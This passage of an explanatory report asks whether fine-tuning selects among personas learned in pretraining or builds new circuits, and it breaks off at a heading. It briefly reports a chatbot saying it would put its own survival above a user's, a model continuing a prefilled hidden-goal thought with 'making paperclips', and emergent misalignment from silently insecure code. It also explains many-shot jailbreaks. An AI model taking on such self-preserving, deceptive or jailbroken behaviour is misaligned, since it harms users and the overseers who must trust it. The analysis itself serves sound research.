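# Whether fine-tuning reweights personas learned in pretraining or builds new circuits

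## Pretraining, fine-tuning and what would count as a new circuit

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on far less data, until it behaves like an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps a fairly steady manner. Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning does inside the network. Some think it mostly changes how strongly and how often the network uses computations formed in pretraining, including the characters, or personas, that the network learned to write as. Others think it can also form new computations. The questions are which of these happens, under what kind of training,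 and whether anyone could tell by examining the inside of the network.

### From text prediction to an assistant

Predicting text well takes more than grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a document that opens with a multiplication problem and the first line of a worked solution. To continue it correctly, a network needs some procedure for multiplying. To continue a story about two former colleagues who want the same job, it needs something that tracks what each of them wants. (Stories like that are the starting point for their persona selection model, the claim that pretraining teaches many characters and later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant.)

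A base model is a network that has been pretrained but not trained further, and it only continues documents. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might well continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant, usually in several stages.

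In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations and train the model to predict the assistant's replies, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Preference training uses comparisons between replies. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to people's judgments of which reply is better, then adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, where the model attempts a problem many times and a program scores each attempt. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics as typical checks.

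These stages used to take much less compute than pretraining. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, Lambert puts reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million spent pretraining the base model. He adds that the share has grown a good deal since, which is one reason to be careful about applying conclusions from older, lighter fine-tuning to current models.

### Capability and disposition

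Lambert gives two models the same opening words, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush and then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models could produce the fact, but they differ in what they tend to write after it.

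Capability means what a model can do under some prompt or light adaptation. Disposition means what it tends to do among the things it can do, such as refusing, flattering or deceiving. The definition of capability is imprecise because nobody has fixed the point at which adaptation stops being light. Marks and colleagues describe an early way of getting a base model to act as an assistant, which was to place fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. This doesn't change the network, so it seems fair to say that the base model already had the ability. That conclusion is less certain when the ability appears after a short period of training, which does change the network.

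### Weights, activations and circuits

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for a particular input. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which changes the activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the network keeps a running vector, often thousands of numbers long, called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe it as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ does this:

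$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Attention heads mainly move information from one token position to another. The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the information at each position, and often retrieve facts. Since each component only adds to the residual stream, a researcher can split the sum into separate contributions, or add their own vector at an intermediate layer.

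A direction is a vector in this activation space along which a concept or trait varies. The further the activations lie along it, the more of the concept is present. Researchers work with directions rather than single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many concepts correspond well to straight-line directions but others do not, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation. They also warn that a direction that controls refusal, for example, need not be the only place where the network represents refusal.

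A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. A standard example uses two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records, at each token, which token came before it. The later head uses those records to find where the current token last appeared, and copies the token that followed it. If "Dalloway" followed "Mrs" earlier in the text, the circuit makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs".

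### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations at a given layer, such as whether the input is hostile. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the network uses it. A complicated probe may learn to compute the property itself, so careful researchers use simple probes and compare their accuracy with that on a control task with random labels.

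Steering tests whether a direction $v$ in a model's activations causally influences its behavior. Researchers replace the activations $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They often compute $v$ as the average activation on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it complies with. If refusals become more frequent as $\alpha$ rises, the direction influences refusal. This does not show how the model ordinarily arrives at a refusal, since the added vector may act on several things at once or through a route the model does not normally use.

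Ablation goes the other way and removes a component or a direction. For a direction, the researcher subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

If a behavior disappears when a researcher removes a component, it depended on that component or on something else removed with it, since a component can rarely be removed without affecting others. The researcher can conclude little if the behavior survives, because networks are redundant and another component may carry the same information.

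Probing and steering require someone to name the trait in advance, but a sparse autoencoder can turn up things nobody had thought to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. Researchers then label the entries by looking at the texts that activate them. However, some entries never activate, others duplicate each other, and an entry with a persuasive label may play no causal part in the model's behavior.

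### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which needs less compute and memory. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small addition, so that the model runs on $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices and their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 LoRA trains 8,192. The rank-1 change depends on only one direction in the input and alters the output along only one direction.

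A low-rank update is enough surprisingly often. Hu and colleagues found that rank-1 updates to GPT-3 were competitive on two tasks, though they did not expect low rank to work everywhere. For example, they suggested that adapting a model to a language missing from pretraining might require retraining the whole model. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports consistent results. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on supervised datasets of ordinary post-training size but fell behind once the data exceeded what the added weights could store. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

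In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with a still smaller variant of LoRA. By training just thirteen numbers, or 26 bytes, they raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on a set of grade-school word problems from 76 to 91 percent. Supervised fine-tuning with the same thirteen numbers reached only 83 percent. Twenty-six bytes are probably too few to hold a new method of doing arithmetic. More likely, the training made the model more reliable at using methods it already had, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. A large weight change would not be evidence of new circuits, though, because full fine-tuning can change billions of weights whether or not the task requires it.

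The training method also affects what looks new. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the main axes of weight matrices before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to the existing axes. LoRA at low and moderate ranks added prominent new axes, called intruder dimensions, that were nearly unrelated to any in the original matrix. When the researchers scaled these down, the model recovered much of its lost skill at predicting ordinary text and lost very little performance on the task it had just learned. A conspicuous new structure in the weights may therefore be largely a by-product of the training method. Many researchers study fine-tuning through LoRA because it needs less computing power, and they have to allow for this effect.

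### Three possible outcomes

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, ask whether fine-tuning produces entirely new capabilities or only adjusts existing ones. A made-up case helps divide the possibilities more finely. Suppose a base model computes whether a film review is favorable as it reads it.

Fine-tuning might only make the model output that verdict where it would previously have continued the review. This is reweighting, in which the network uses existing computations more or less than before and forms no new ones. If this is what happens, the same direction or circuit should be present in both models and differ only in how strongly or how often it is active. Steering the base model along its own "favorable" direction should produce the new behavior, and ablating that direction in the fine-tuned model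 should remove it. A well-chosen prompt should also produce the behavior in the base model.

Suppose instead that developers train the model to give the opposite verdict. The simplest way to do this is to slightly transform the existing computation by flipping its result near the output. A probe on the middle layers of the fine-tuned model would still decode "favorable" when the model writes "unfavorable", and ablating a few late components would restore the old answers. Jain and colleagues call a small, localized addition of this kind a wrapper. Their definition of capability fits this case because it doesn't depend on the network's final output. A network has a capability if a simple linear readout from some layer gives the right answer for every input in a stated domain.

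Now suppose developers train the model to say whether the number of letters in the review is divisible by seven. Computing this would rarely help a base model predict text, so the network may have to form a new computation during fine-tuning. To show that it did, a researcher would want to find the components the fine-tuned model needs for the task and establish that nothing in the base model does the same job. No prompt should elicit the answer from the base model, and no simple probe should find the intermediate results there.

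Much of this evidence is negative, which makes it weak here. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from one that fine-tuning introduced. They recommend treating any claim that a feature is exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. Finding that different components perform a task after fine-tuning doesn't establish that the circuit is new either, because studies of training over time show that an algorithm can persist while the components that implement it change.

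Jain and colleagues also list deletion of a capability. Deletion produces the same behavior as reweighting to zero, but a little further training can help distinguish them. If the capability comes back faster than a network could learn it from scratch, it was probably reweighted rather than deleted.

The difference between transforming a computation and forming a new one is a matter of degree. If $f$ is what the base model computes and $g$ is what fine-tuning adds, the fine-tuned model computes $g(f(x))$. Flipping a verdict takes only a very small $g$. The letter-counting circuit has the same form, since it also reads pretrained results from the residual stream, such as which tokens are present and perhaps how they are spelled. Its $g$ computes more of the answer, but no particular amount marks the boundary. It is more informative to report how many components changed, how much of the answer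 a simple probe could already read in the base model, and how much training the change took. Reweighting is also hard to separate from building something new. A model that starts to refuse requests on a new list of topics may use an old refusal mechanism, but something still has to recognize those topics.

### What an inspector would look for

Suppose an inspector has to check a fine-tuned model before release for dangerous changes, such as a tendency to deceive learned from bad training data. If fine-tuning just reweights what the base model learned, the inspector only has to catalog the base model's directions for worrying traits, measure them in both models, and closely examine any whose measurements differ. Marks and colleagues cite several studies that lend this approach some support, in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model also worked well on its post-trained version. But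 a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct nearly all of a model's activity and still miss the small part that matters.

If fine-tuning can build new circuits, a catalog drawn from the base model may not include the circuit that matters. The inspector then has to search without knowing what to look for, using methods that misclassify rotated features as new ones. Behavioral tests alone will not solve this problem because, as Barez and colleagues observe, they can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

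Reweighting has safety risks too. If safety training only turns down a harmful ability, the ability is still in the network, and later fine-tuning or a clever prompt may turn it up again. Inspectors also can't rely on the size of the weight change to detect harmful changes, because adjusting just thirteen numbers had a large effect on one model's arithmetic.

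## The view that fine-tuning selects among characters learned in pretraining

Pretraining text comes from many people who disagree with one another, so a network that predicts it well needs to infer what sort of person wrote the passage it is continuing. According to the selection view, a base model learns to write as many different characters in this way, and post-training mostly determines which of them the assistant will be. The idea began as a claim about base models and later became a claim about fine-tuning.

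### Models of authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) claims that language models, when predicting the next word, sometimes form a rough and partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text so far. It also claims that these representations influence what the model writes next, much as a speaker's intentions influence what the speaker says.

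To show how this could happen, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by authors with incompatible views. A third believe one set of propositions, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author, whose type is not stated. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict them.

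New articles sampled from the network split in roughly the same proportions as the committee: 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent a B author, and 36 percent only an author who believed everything. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting activations to their average over A articles, it produced A-type text 89 percent of the time. The network as a whole does not encode one consistent set of beliefs, but Andreas could make it write as one type of author without changing its weights.

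Andreas also describes an earlier experiment on real text, which gave messier results. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its activation predicted high or low ratings with 92 percent accuracy. Holding the neuron at an extreme value made the network write favorable or unfavorable reviews. Both experiments used small networks that had not been fine-tuned, so they support the claim that pretraining teaches characters but don't show what post-training does with them.

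### Role-play and simulation

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. When developers prompt a base model to act as an assistant, the most likely continuation is what a character matching the prompt's description and sample dialogue would say next.

"Role play with large language models" describes the comparison with an actor as slightly off, because an actor studies one part in advance. A model starts with a distribution of characters that fit the text so far, and the distribution narrows as the conversation goes on. The paper compares this to the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot need not pick one and only has to give answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up, asks what the object was, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will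 sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

Shanahan and colleagues also used two terms that had circulated on AI forums since 2022. The simulator is the base model plus the procedure that samples text from it, and the simulacra are the characters it produces. The distinction helps with questions such as whether a chatbot wants to survive. Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. On this account, a character expressed that wish, and the simulator has no wishes.

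They confined the argument to base models. They said it was unclear how reinforcement learning affects the metaphor, and warned that the distinction between simulator and simulacra might start to break down. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe how the account has changed since. It first treated characters as short-lived products of role-play. It now holds that post-training and system prompts shape one particular character, a helpful AI assistant, and that the model by default predicts what this character would do.

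### The persona selection model

The fullest statement of the newer view is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, who say that the ideas in it are not original to them. It makes two claims:

1. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text.
2. Post-training refines the model's picture of one persona, the Assistant, and users of an AI assistant are mainly interacting with that persona.

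Marks and colleagues also describe this in terms of probability. A base model has, in effect, a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, including helpful, rude and manipulative versions. Each training example is evidence that adds weight to the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that reply and reduces the weight of the others. In a shorter statement of the theory, they say that fine-tuning refines the Assistant roughly within the space of personas that already exist.

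Some of the evidence for this view comes from odd behavior that post-training had no reason to reward. When researchers started a private chain of thought for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued it with "making paperclips", a stock goal from stories about AI takeover. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer. Both responses seem to draw on material from pretraining. The paperclip example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the opening words strongly suggested a villain.

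Marks and colleagues say that the Assistant need not be one consistent character, because training still leaves a distribution over characters that a prompt can shift further. They use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a prompt full of examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests gives overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. A model may also drop the character completely. When a user's whole message was a placeholder word in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 carried on as if it were in the middle of a Python script. A model can also portray the Assistant poorly, for example when it cannot count the letters in a word that the Assistant ought to be able to spell.

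The persona selection model also allows post-training to add new capabilities. No character in the pretraining text knows the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call external tools, so post-training has to teach it. Marks and colleagues describe this as the network learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. The network could do this by storing one more fact about a character or by forming a new circuit, and the theory is compatible with either.

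They are confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave. They are less sure that it will hold up as post-training grows, or that it is complete, since post-training might also produce goals that belong to no persona. They also list as open questions what exactly a persona is and which kinds of learning the theory excludes. Until someone answers the second question, it will be hard to say what would refute the theory.

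### A mixture of characters

The idea is easier to examine as a formula. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a reply, and $k$ a character that the model can write as. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, k)$$

Here $p(k \mid x)$ is the weight on character $k$ given the prompt, and $p(y \mid x, k)$ is the chance that this character would give the reply. Andreas's encyclopedia is a mixture of this kind with three equal weights. In the purest form of the selection view, training changes only $p(k \mid x)$. After an example in which the reply to $x$ was $y$, the new weights follow from Bayes' rule:

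$$p_{\text{new}}(k \mid x) = \frac{p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, k)}{\sum_j p(j \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, j)}$$

The starting numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose a base model's Assistant might be a competent programmer, a careless one or a malicious one. Developers fine-tune the model on examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the reply contains an undisclosed security hole.

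| Character | Starting weight | Chance of silently writing insecure code | Weight after one example | Weight after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 24% | 1% |
| Careless | 0.08 | 0.2 | 43% | 31% |
| Malicious | 0.02 | 0.6 | 32% | 69% |

The malicious character starts with a probability of 0.02. Multiplying that by 0.6, the probability of the first example under that character, gives 0.012. The same calculation gives 0.009 for the competent character and 0.016 for the careless one. The three products add up to 0.037, so the malicious character's probability rises to about 32 percent. It starts as the least likely of the three but leads after two examples, because the examples are most likely under that character.

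This could affect behavior that has nothing to do with code. Suppose the malicious character gives dangerous medical advice half the time and the other two never do. The model's rate of dangerous advice would rise from 1 percent to 16 percent after one example and 34 percent after two, although neither example mentioned medicine. Marks and colleagues give this explanation for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow training on narrow harmful data. But the formula alone doesn't predict this spillover, because the weight $p(k \mid x)$ can be different for every prompt. Training could in principle raise the malicious character's weight on coding prompts without raising it on medical ones. To predict the spillover, we must also assume that the model treats the Assistant as much the same character from one prompt to the next.

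Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class on security, and each of the three characters would comply 95 percent of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies every weight by 0.95 and then divides by 0.95, so the weights stay the same, and the same insecure code gives no evidence about which character the Assistant is. This is the reasoning behind inoculation prompting, in which developers reword training prompts so that an unwanted reply becomes an acceptable one.

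The results depend heavily on the invented numbers. An example raises a character's weight only if that character was more likely than the model as a whole to give the reply. If the malicious character silently wrote insecure code only 20 percent of the time, the same as the careless one, two examples would leave the careless character with 78 percent of the weight and the malicious one with 20 percent. Most insecure code probably comes from careless or hurried people. Anyone using the mixture to explain an experiment should say in advance which characters and probabilities they are assuming, because with enough freedom to choose them they could fit almost any outcome.

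If training changes only the characters' weights in the mixture, the model can never give a reply more often than the character most inclined to give it. In the example, training could not push the rate of insecure code above 60 percent. If developers measured 95 percent, either the list of characters was incomplete or training had altered the characters.

Ordinary training pushes on both. Suppose the network sets the weights by giving each character a score, exponentiating the scores and rescaling them to sum to one. The slope of $\log p(y \mid x)$ with respect to character $k$'s score is then

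$$p(k \mid x, y) - p(k \mid x)$$

where $p(k \mid x, y)$ is the weight Bayes' rule would give $k$ after the example. Gradient descent therefore raises the scores of exactly those characters that Bayes' rule favors. For the parameters $\theta$ that govern how the characters behave, however, the slope is

$$\sum_k p(k \mid x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x, k)$$

which is generally not zero. The first insecure example makes the malicious character more prominent, and it also makes each character somewhat more inclined to write insecure code. Nothing in the training objective prefers the first kind of change. If selection dominates in practice, the reason must lie in how networks learn.

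*R²A* (2026), which describes a method for training models to keep to a specified persona, splits behavior into selecting a persona and then realizing it. It presents this split as a description of what the system does, which need not correspond to separate modules in the network.

### Fine-tuning as conditioning

Conditioning a probability distribution means updating it on evidence. A prompt conditions a base model, since the model's predictions depend on the preceding text. Marks and colleagues describe a strict version of the selection view in which fine-tuning also conditions the model. The fine-tuned model would still predict text, but with different probabilities for who is writing.

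A mathematical result seems to support this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually also penalize the model for drifting away from the model they started with. They measure the drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the model in training, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

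$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best possible $\pi$ looks like. They write the result for whole texts. Applied to the replies to one prompt, it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

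where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, write out the KL term and collect the logarithms, which turns the objective into

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is optimal when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. $\pi^*$ has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

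Suppose the starting model gives a certain candid reply 1 percent of the time, and its reward is one point higher than that of every other reply. The best model gives that reply 2.7 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 36 percent of the time with $\beta = 0.25$. With no penalty, the best model gives it every time. Korbak and colleagues call this last outcome "distribution collapse" and argue that the penalty preserves the variety and fluency of the original model.

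Actual training only approaches this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on using predictive models safely, interprets the theorem as describing an update of the pretrained model on the reward, but considers it only suggestive of what happens in practice. It adds that developers often get much the same effect by stopping training early, which the theorem probably doesn't cover.

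Even at the optimum, the result concerns replies and not characters. Substituting the mixture for $\pi_0$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, k)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training scales the probability of each reply according to its reward, whichever character gives it. Characters who tend to give good replies gain weight, and each character also becomes more likely to give its better replies. For example, if polite replies are rewarded, a rude character who is occasionally polite becomes more polite. So even ideal training of this kind changes the characters as well as choosing among them.

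We can infer even less from the result about the weights. As long as the reward has an upper limit, someone could sample exactly from $\pi^*$ without changing any weights, by drawing replies from the base model and keeping each one with a probability proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Korbak and colleagues similarly separate the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. They count filtering a model's samples and fine-tuning the model as two such methods, and note that there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces the target.

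Conversely, a simple reweighting of replies can require a new computation. In the earlier task of checking whether a film review's letter count is divisible by seven, a base model that cannot count the letters might answer "no" 80 percent of the time and "yes" 20 percent, whatever the review. If developers reward correct answers, $\pi^*$ only adjusts the odds between two replies that the base model already gives. But the direction of the adjustment depends on the review, and the network has to count letters to determine it.

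The formula fits any change to the model. For any other model $\pi_1$, if the reward is defined as $\beta \log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$, the optimum is $\pi_1$ itself, provided the starting model $\pi_0$ gives every reply some probability, as language models normally do. So describing a fine-tuned model as a reweighted version of its base model gives no evidence about which circuits it uses. For a particular reward and penalty, the formula does limit how far the model's outputs should move.

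Marks and colleagues think the strict conditioning view is somewhat too strong, and one of their experiments shows why. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage, written in a user's voice, that announced a coin flip. Heads meant the assistant would solve a simple probability problem, and tails meant it would write code for poisoning a city's water supply. The passage stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with heads 88 percent of the time and tails 1 percent. Across fifty versions of the experiment, Sonnet 4.5's base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds.

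If fine-tuning had only changed the model's expectations about the Assistant, its predictions of other people's coin flips should not favor the outcomes the Assistant would like. The result doesn't refute milder versions of the selection view, since training may have strengthened the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes, whoever is speaking. Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found some features only in post-trained models, though in one study these were less than 1 percent of all features.

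### Why training might favor selection

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to explain most of what an assistant does. The first is that post-training may teach little that is new. For example, a base model is trained on both good and bad code and can write either. It often writes bad code because that is the more likely continuation, and post-training brings out its existing ability to write good code. They describe the evidence for this idea as poorly understood, and the studies they cite conflict. One found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to learn the skill from scratch.

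Their second reason is that reusing characters is a simple way to fit the post-training data. By the end of pretraining, a network can already model people with many different goals in many situations. The post-training data is quite narrow and nearly always consists of replies from one helpful, knowledgeable speaker. A network that can already write such a speaker needs only modest adjustments. Building a separate system for pursuing goals would take much larger changes, and gradient descent probably finds the small adjustments first.

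Reusing a character is plausibly easier than learning new behavior from scratch in ordinary chat training, but this depends on the task. Networks starting from random weights have reached superhuman play at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate and so no characters to reuse. Marks and colleagues accept that much heavier post-training would leave more room for goals that belong to no persona. They suggest that the advantage of reuse might also shrink if developers trained models on tasks that no human-like character could do, such as directly operating machinery in hundreds of scattered factories.

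They compare reuse to the evolution of forelimbs, in which one ancestral arrangement of bones gave rise to many different limbs. This comparison supports a weaker claim than pure selection. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper share their bones with the human arm, but evolution reshaped those bones into new limbs rather than making an existing limb more common. Post-training could likewise start from a pretrained character and produce something that no longer resembles any character in the training text. Reuse of old parts is therefore good evidence against construction from scratch, but much weaker evidence that training only changed how likely the model is to use each existing character.

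### What the selection view predicts

If fine-tuning selects among existing characters, the base model should already contain internal directions for the traits that fine-tuning brings out. Work on persona vectors and on the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how assistant-like a model's character is, tests this directly. The test is strongest when researchers find the directions in the base model first and then use them to predict the effects of training, because fine-tuning could have created a direction that is found only afterward.

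If this view is right, the side effects of narrow training should also depend on which traits occur together in the pretraining text. Training a model on one bad habit should give it other habits common among people who have that one, and changing the apparent reason for an act should change the side effects even when the act is the same. There would be no reason to expect either result if fine-tuning simply attached new responses to particular prompts.

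If fine-tuning selects among characters learned in pretraining, developers should be able to change the assistant by changing those characters. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining data made the assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) inserts short first-person reflections into pretraining documents, written in the voice of a character with specified values. Post-training is then supposed to attach the assistant to that character "rather than compile a new one". A demanding test would be whether the assistant shows values that appeared only in the reflections and never in its post-training examples.

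Finally, the selection view predicts that assistants will not behave in ways that none of the pretrained characters would. This prediction is harder to test because apparent exceptions can be blamed on a lack of ability. When an assistant says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, for example, Marks and colleagues attribute the error to a network that is trying to portray a competent character but can't. That is reasonable for arithmetic slips, but a critic could fairly ask which strange behaviors could not be excused the same way. Skillful behavior that serves no character's aims would be harder to explain, and it should become more common with heavier reinforcement learning if the selection view is becoming less accurate. Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that their theory became less predictive during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they offered this as an intuition,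 not a measurement.

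## The view that alignment is a small addition to what pretraining taught

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". "Alignment" in this debate usually means post-training in general. On this view, a base model can already write many kinds of text, including clear answers to questions, and post-training teaches it to write that kind. The hypothesis concerns only knowledge, ability and style, so someone can accept it without taking a position on personas.

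### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment mostly teaches style, a small number of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and replies, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. They selected 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, took 50 from a collection of language tasks, and wrote the replies to the other 200 prompts themselves. The replies had much the same helpful style even though the prompts varied widely.

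Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good 43 percent of the time against GPT-4, 58 percent against Google's Bard, and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation over several turns even though none of its training examples was a dialogue, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at this.

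This is good evidence that a little data can bring out an assistant's manner. It is weaker evidence about capabilities, because the workers chose the reply they preferred, and few prompts required an answer that was hard to get right. They also preferred GPT-4's reply 57 percent of the time, although GPT-4 had a different base model and its advantage may have come from better pretraining.

### Which tokens change

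In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence by comparing aligned models with their base models token by token. They had the aligned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and reply so far, and recorded where it ranked the aligned model's choice.

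The base model Llama 2 7B ranked the token chosen by its chat version first at 77.7 percent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 percent. Across three pairs of base and fine-tuned models, only about 5 to 8 percent of the fine-tuned model's tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Most of these were words of greeting, transition or refusal, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In one reply about dogs, the base model's predictions matched the fine-tuned model's for the answer, Chihuahua, and for the breed's weight and length.

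The method produces some of this agreement, because the base model is given the aligned model's reply up to that point. Once a reply has started with "Thank you for asking! The", a base model is likely to continue as an assistant would. Lin and colleagues found that the two models' predictions became more alike further into the reply, as we would expect from this explanation.

They also tested whether a base model could write the whole reply. Their prompt, called URIAL, contains general instructions and three sample exchanges, and is 1,011 tokens long. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety, with these averages:

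| Base model | With the URIAL prompt | Official fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 |

As with the earlier prompt of fourteen sample conversations, the base models must already have had the ability, and by this measure they could converse about as well as their fine-tuned versions. But Lin and colleagues found that, with or without their prompt, open models were still weak at code and mathematics, and said that fine-tuning might be necessary for these and for agents.

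The share of tokens that change is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. *ADEPT* (2025) applies the same count to continued pretraining, in which developers train a model on more text, usually to add knowledge. Between 1 and 6 percent of tokens shifted, so training meant to teach facts can change as few tokens as alignment does. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), which covers reasoning and mathematics, 5.5 percent of tokens shifted after supervised fine-tuning and 0.2 percent after reinforcement learning.

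Changing a few tokens can also have a large effect. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a team at Alibaba had a base model write solutions to competition mathematics problems, and substituted tokens from a version trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' predictions differed strongly. Changing about 4 percent of the tokens, or 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8 to 25 percent, which matched the trained version. In the opposite experiment, substituting about 29 tokens from the base model lowered the trained version's accuracy to 8 percent. Where the models differed strongly, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's three most likely more than 90 percent of the time. This looks like reweighting, but the trained network supplied every helpful token, and the experiment doesn't show what it computed to select them.

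It also isn't always clear which tokens are stylistic. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) compares a reasoning model with a smaller ordinary assistant and classes most of the tokens on which they differ, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", as stylistic. But a model that writes "wait" may then find its own mistake, in which case the word was part of how it reached the answer.

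### Performance that keeps rising

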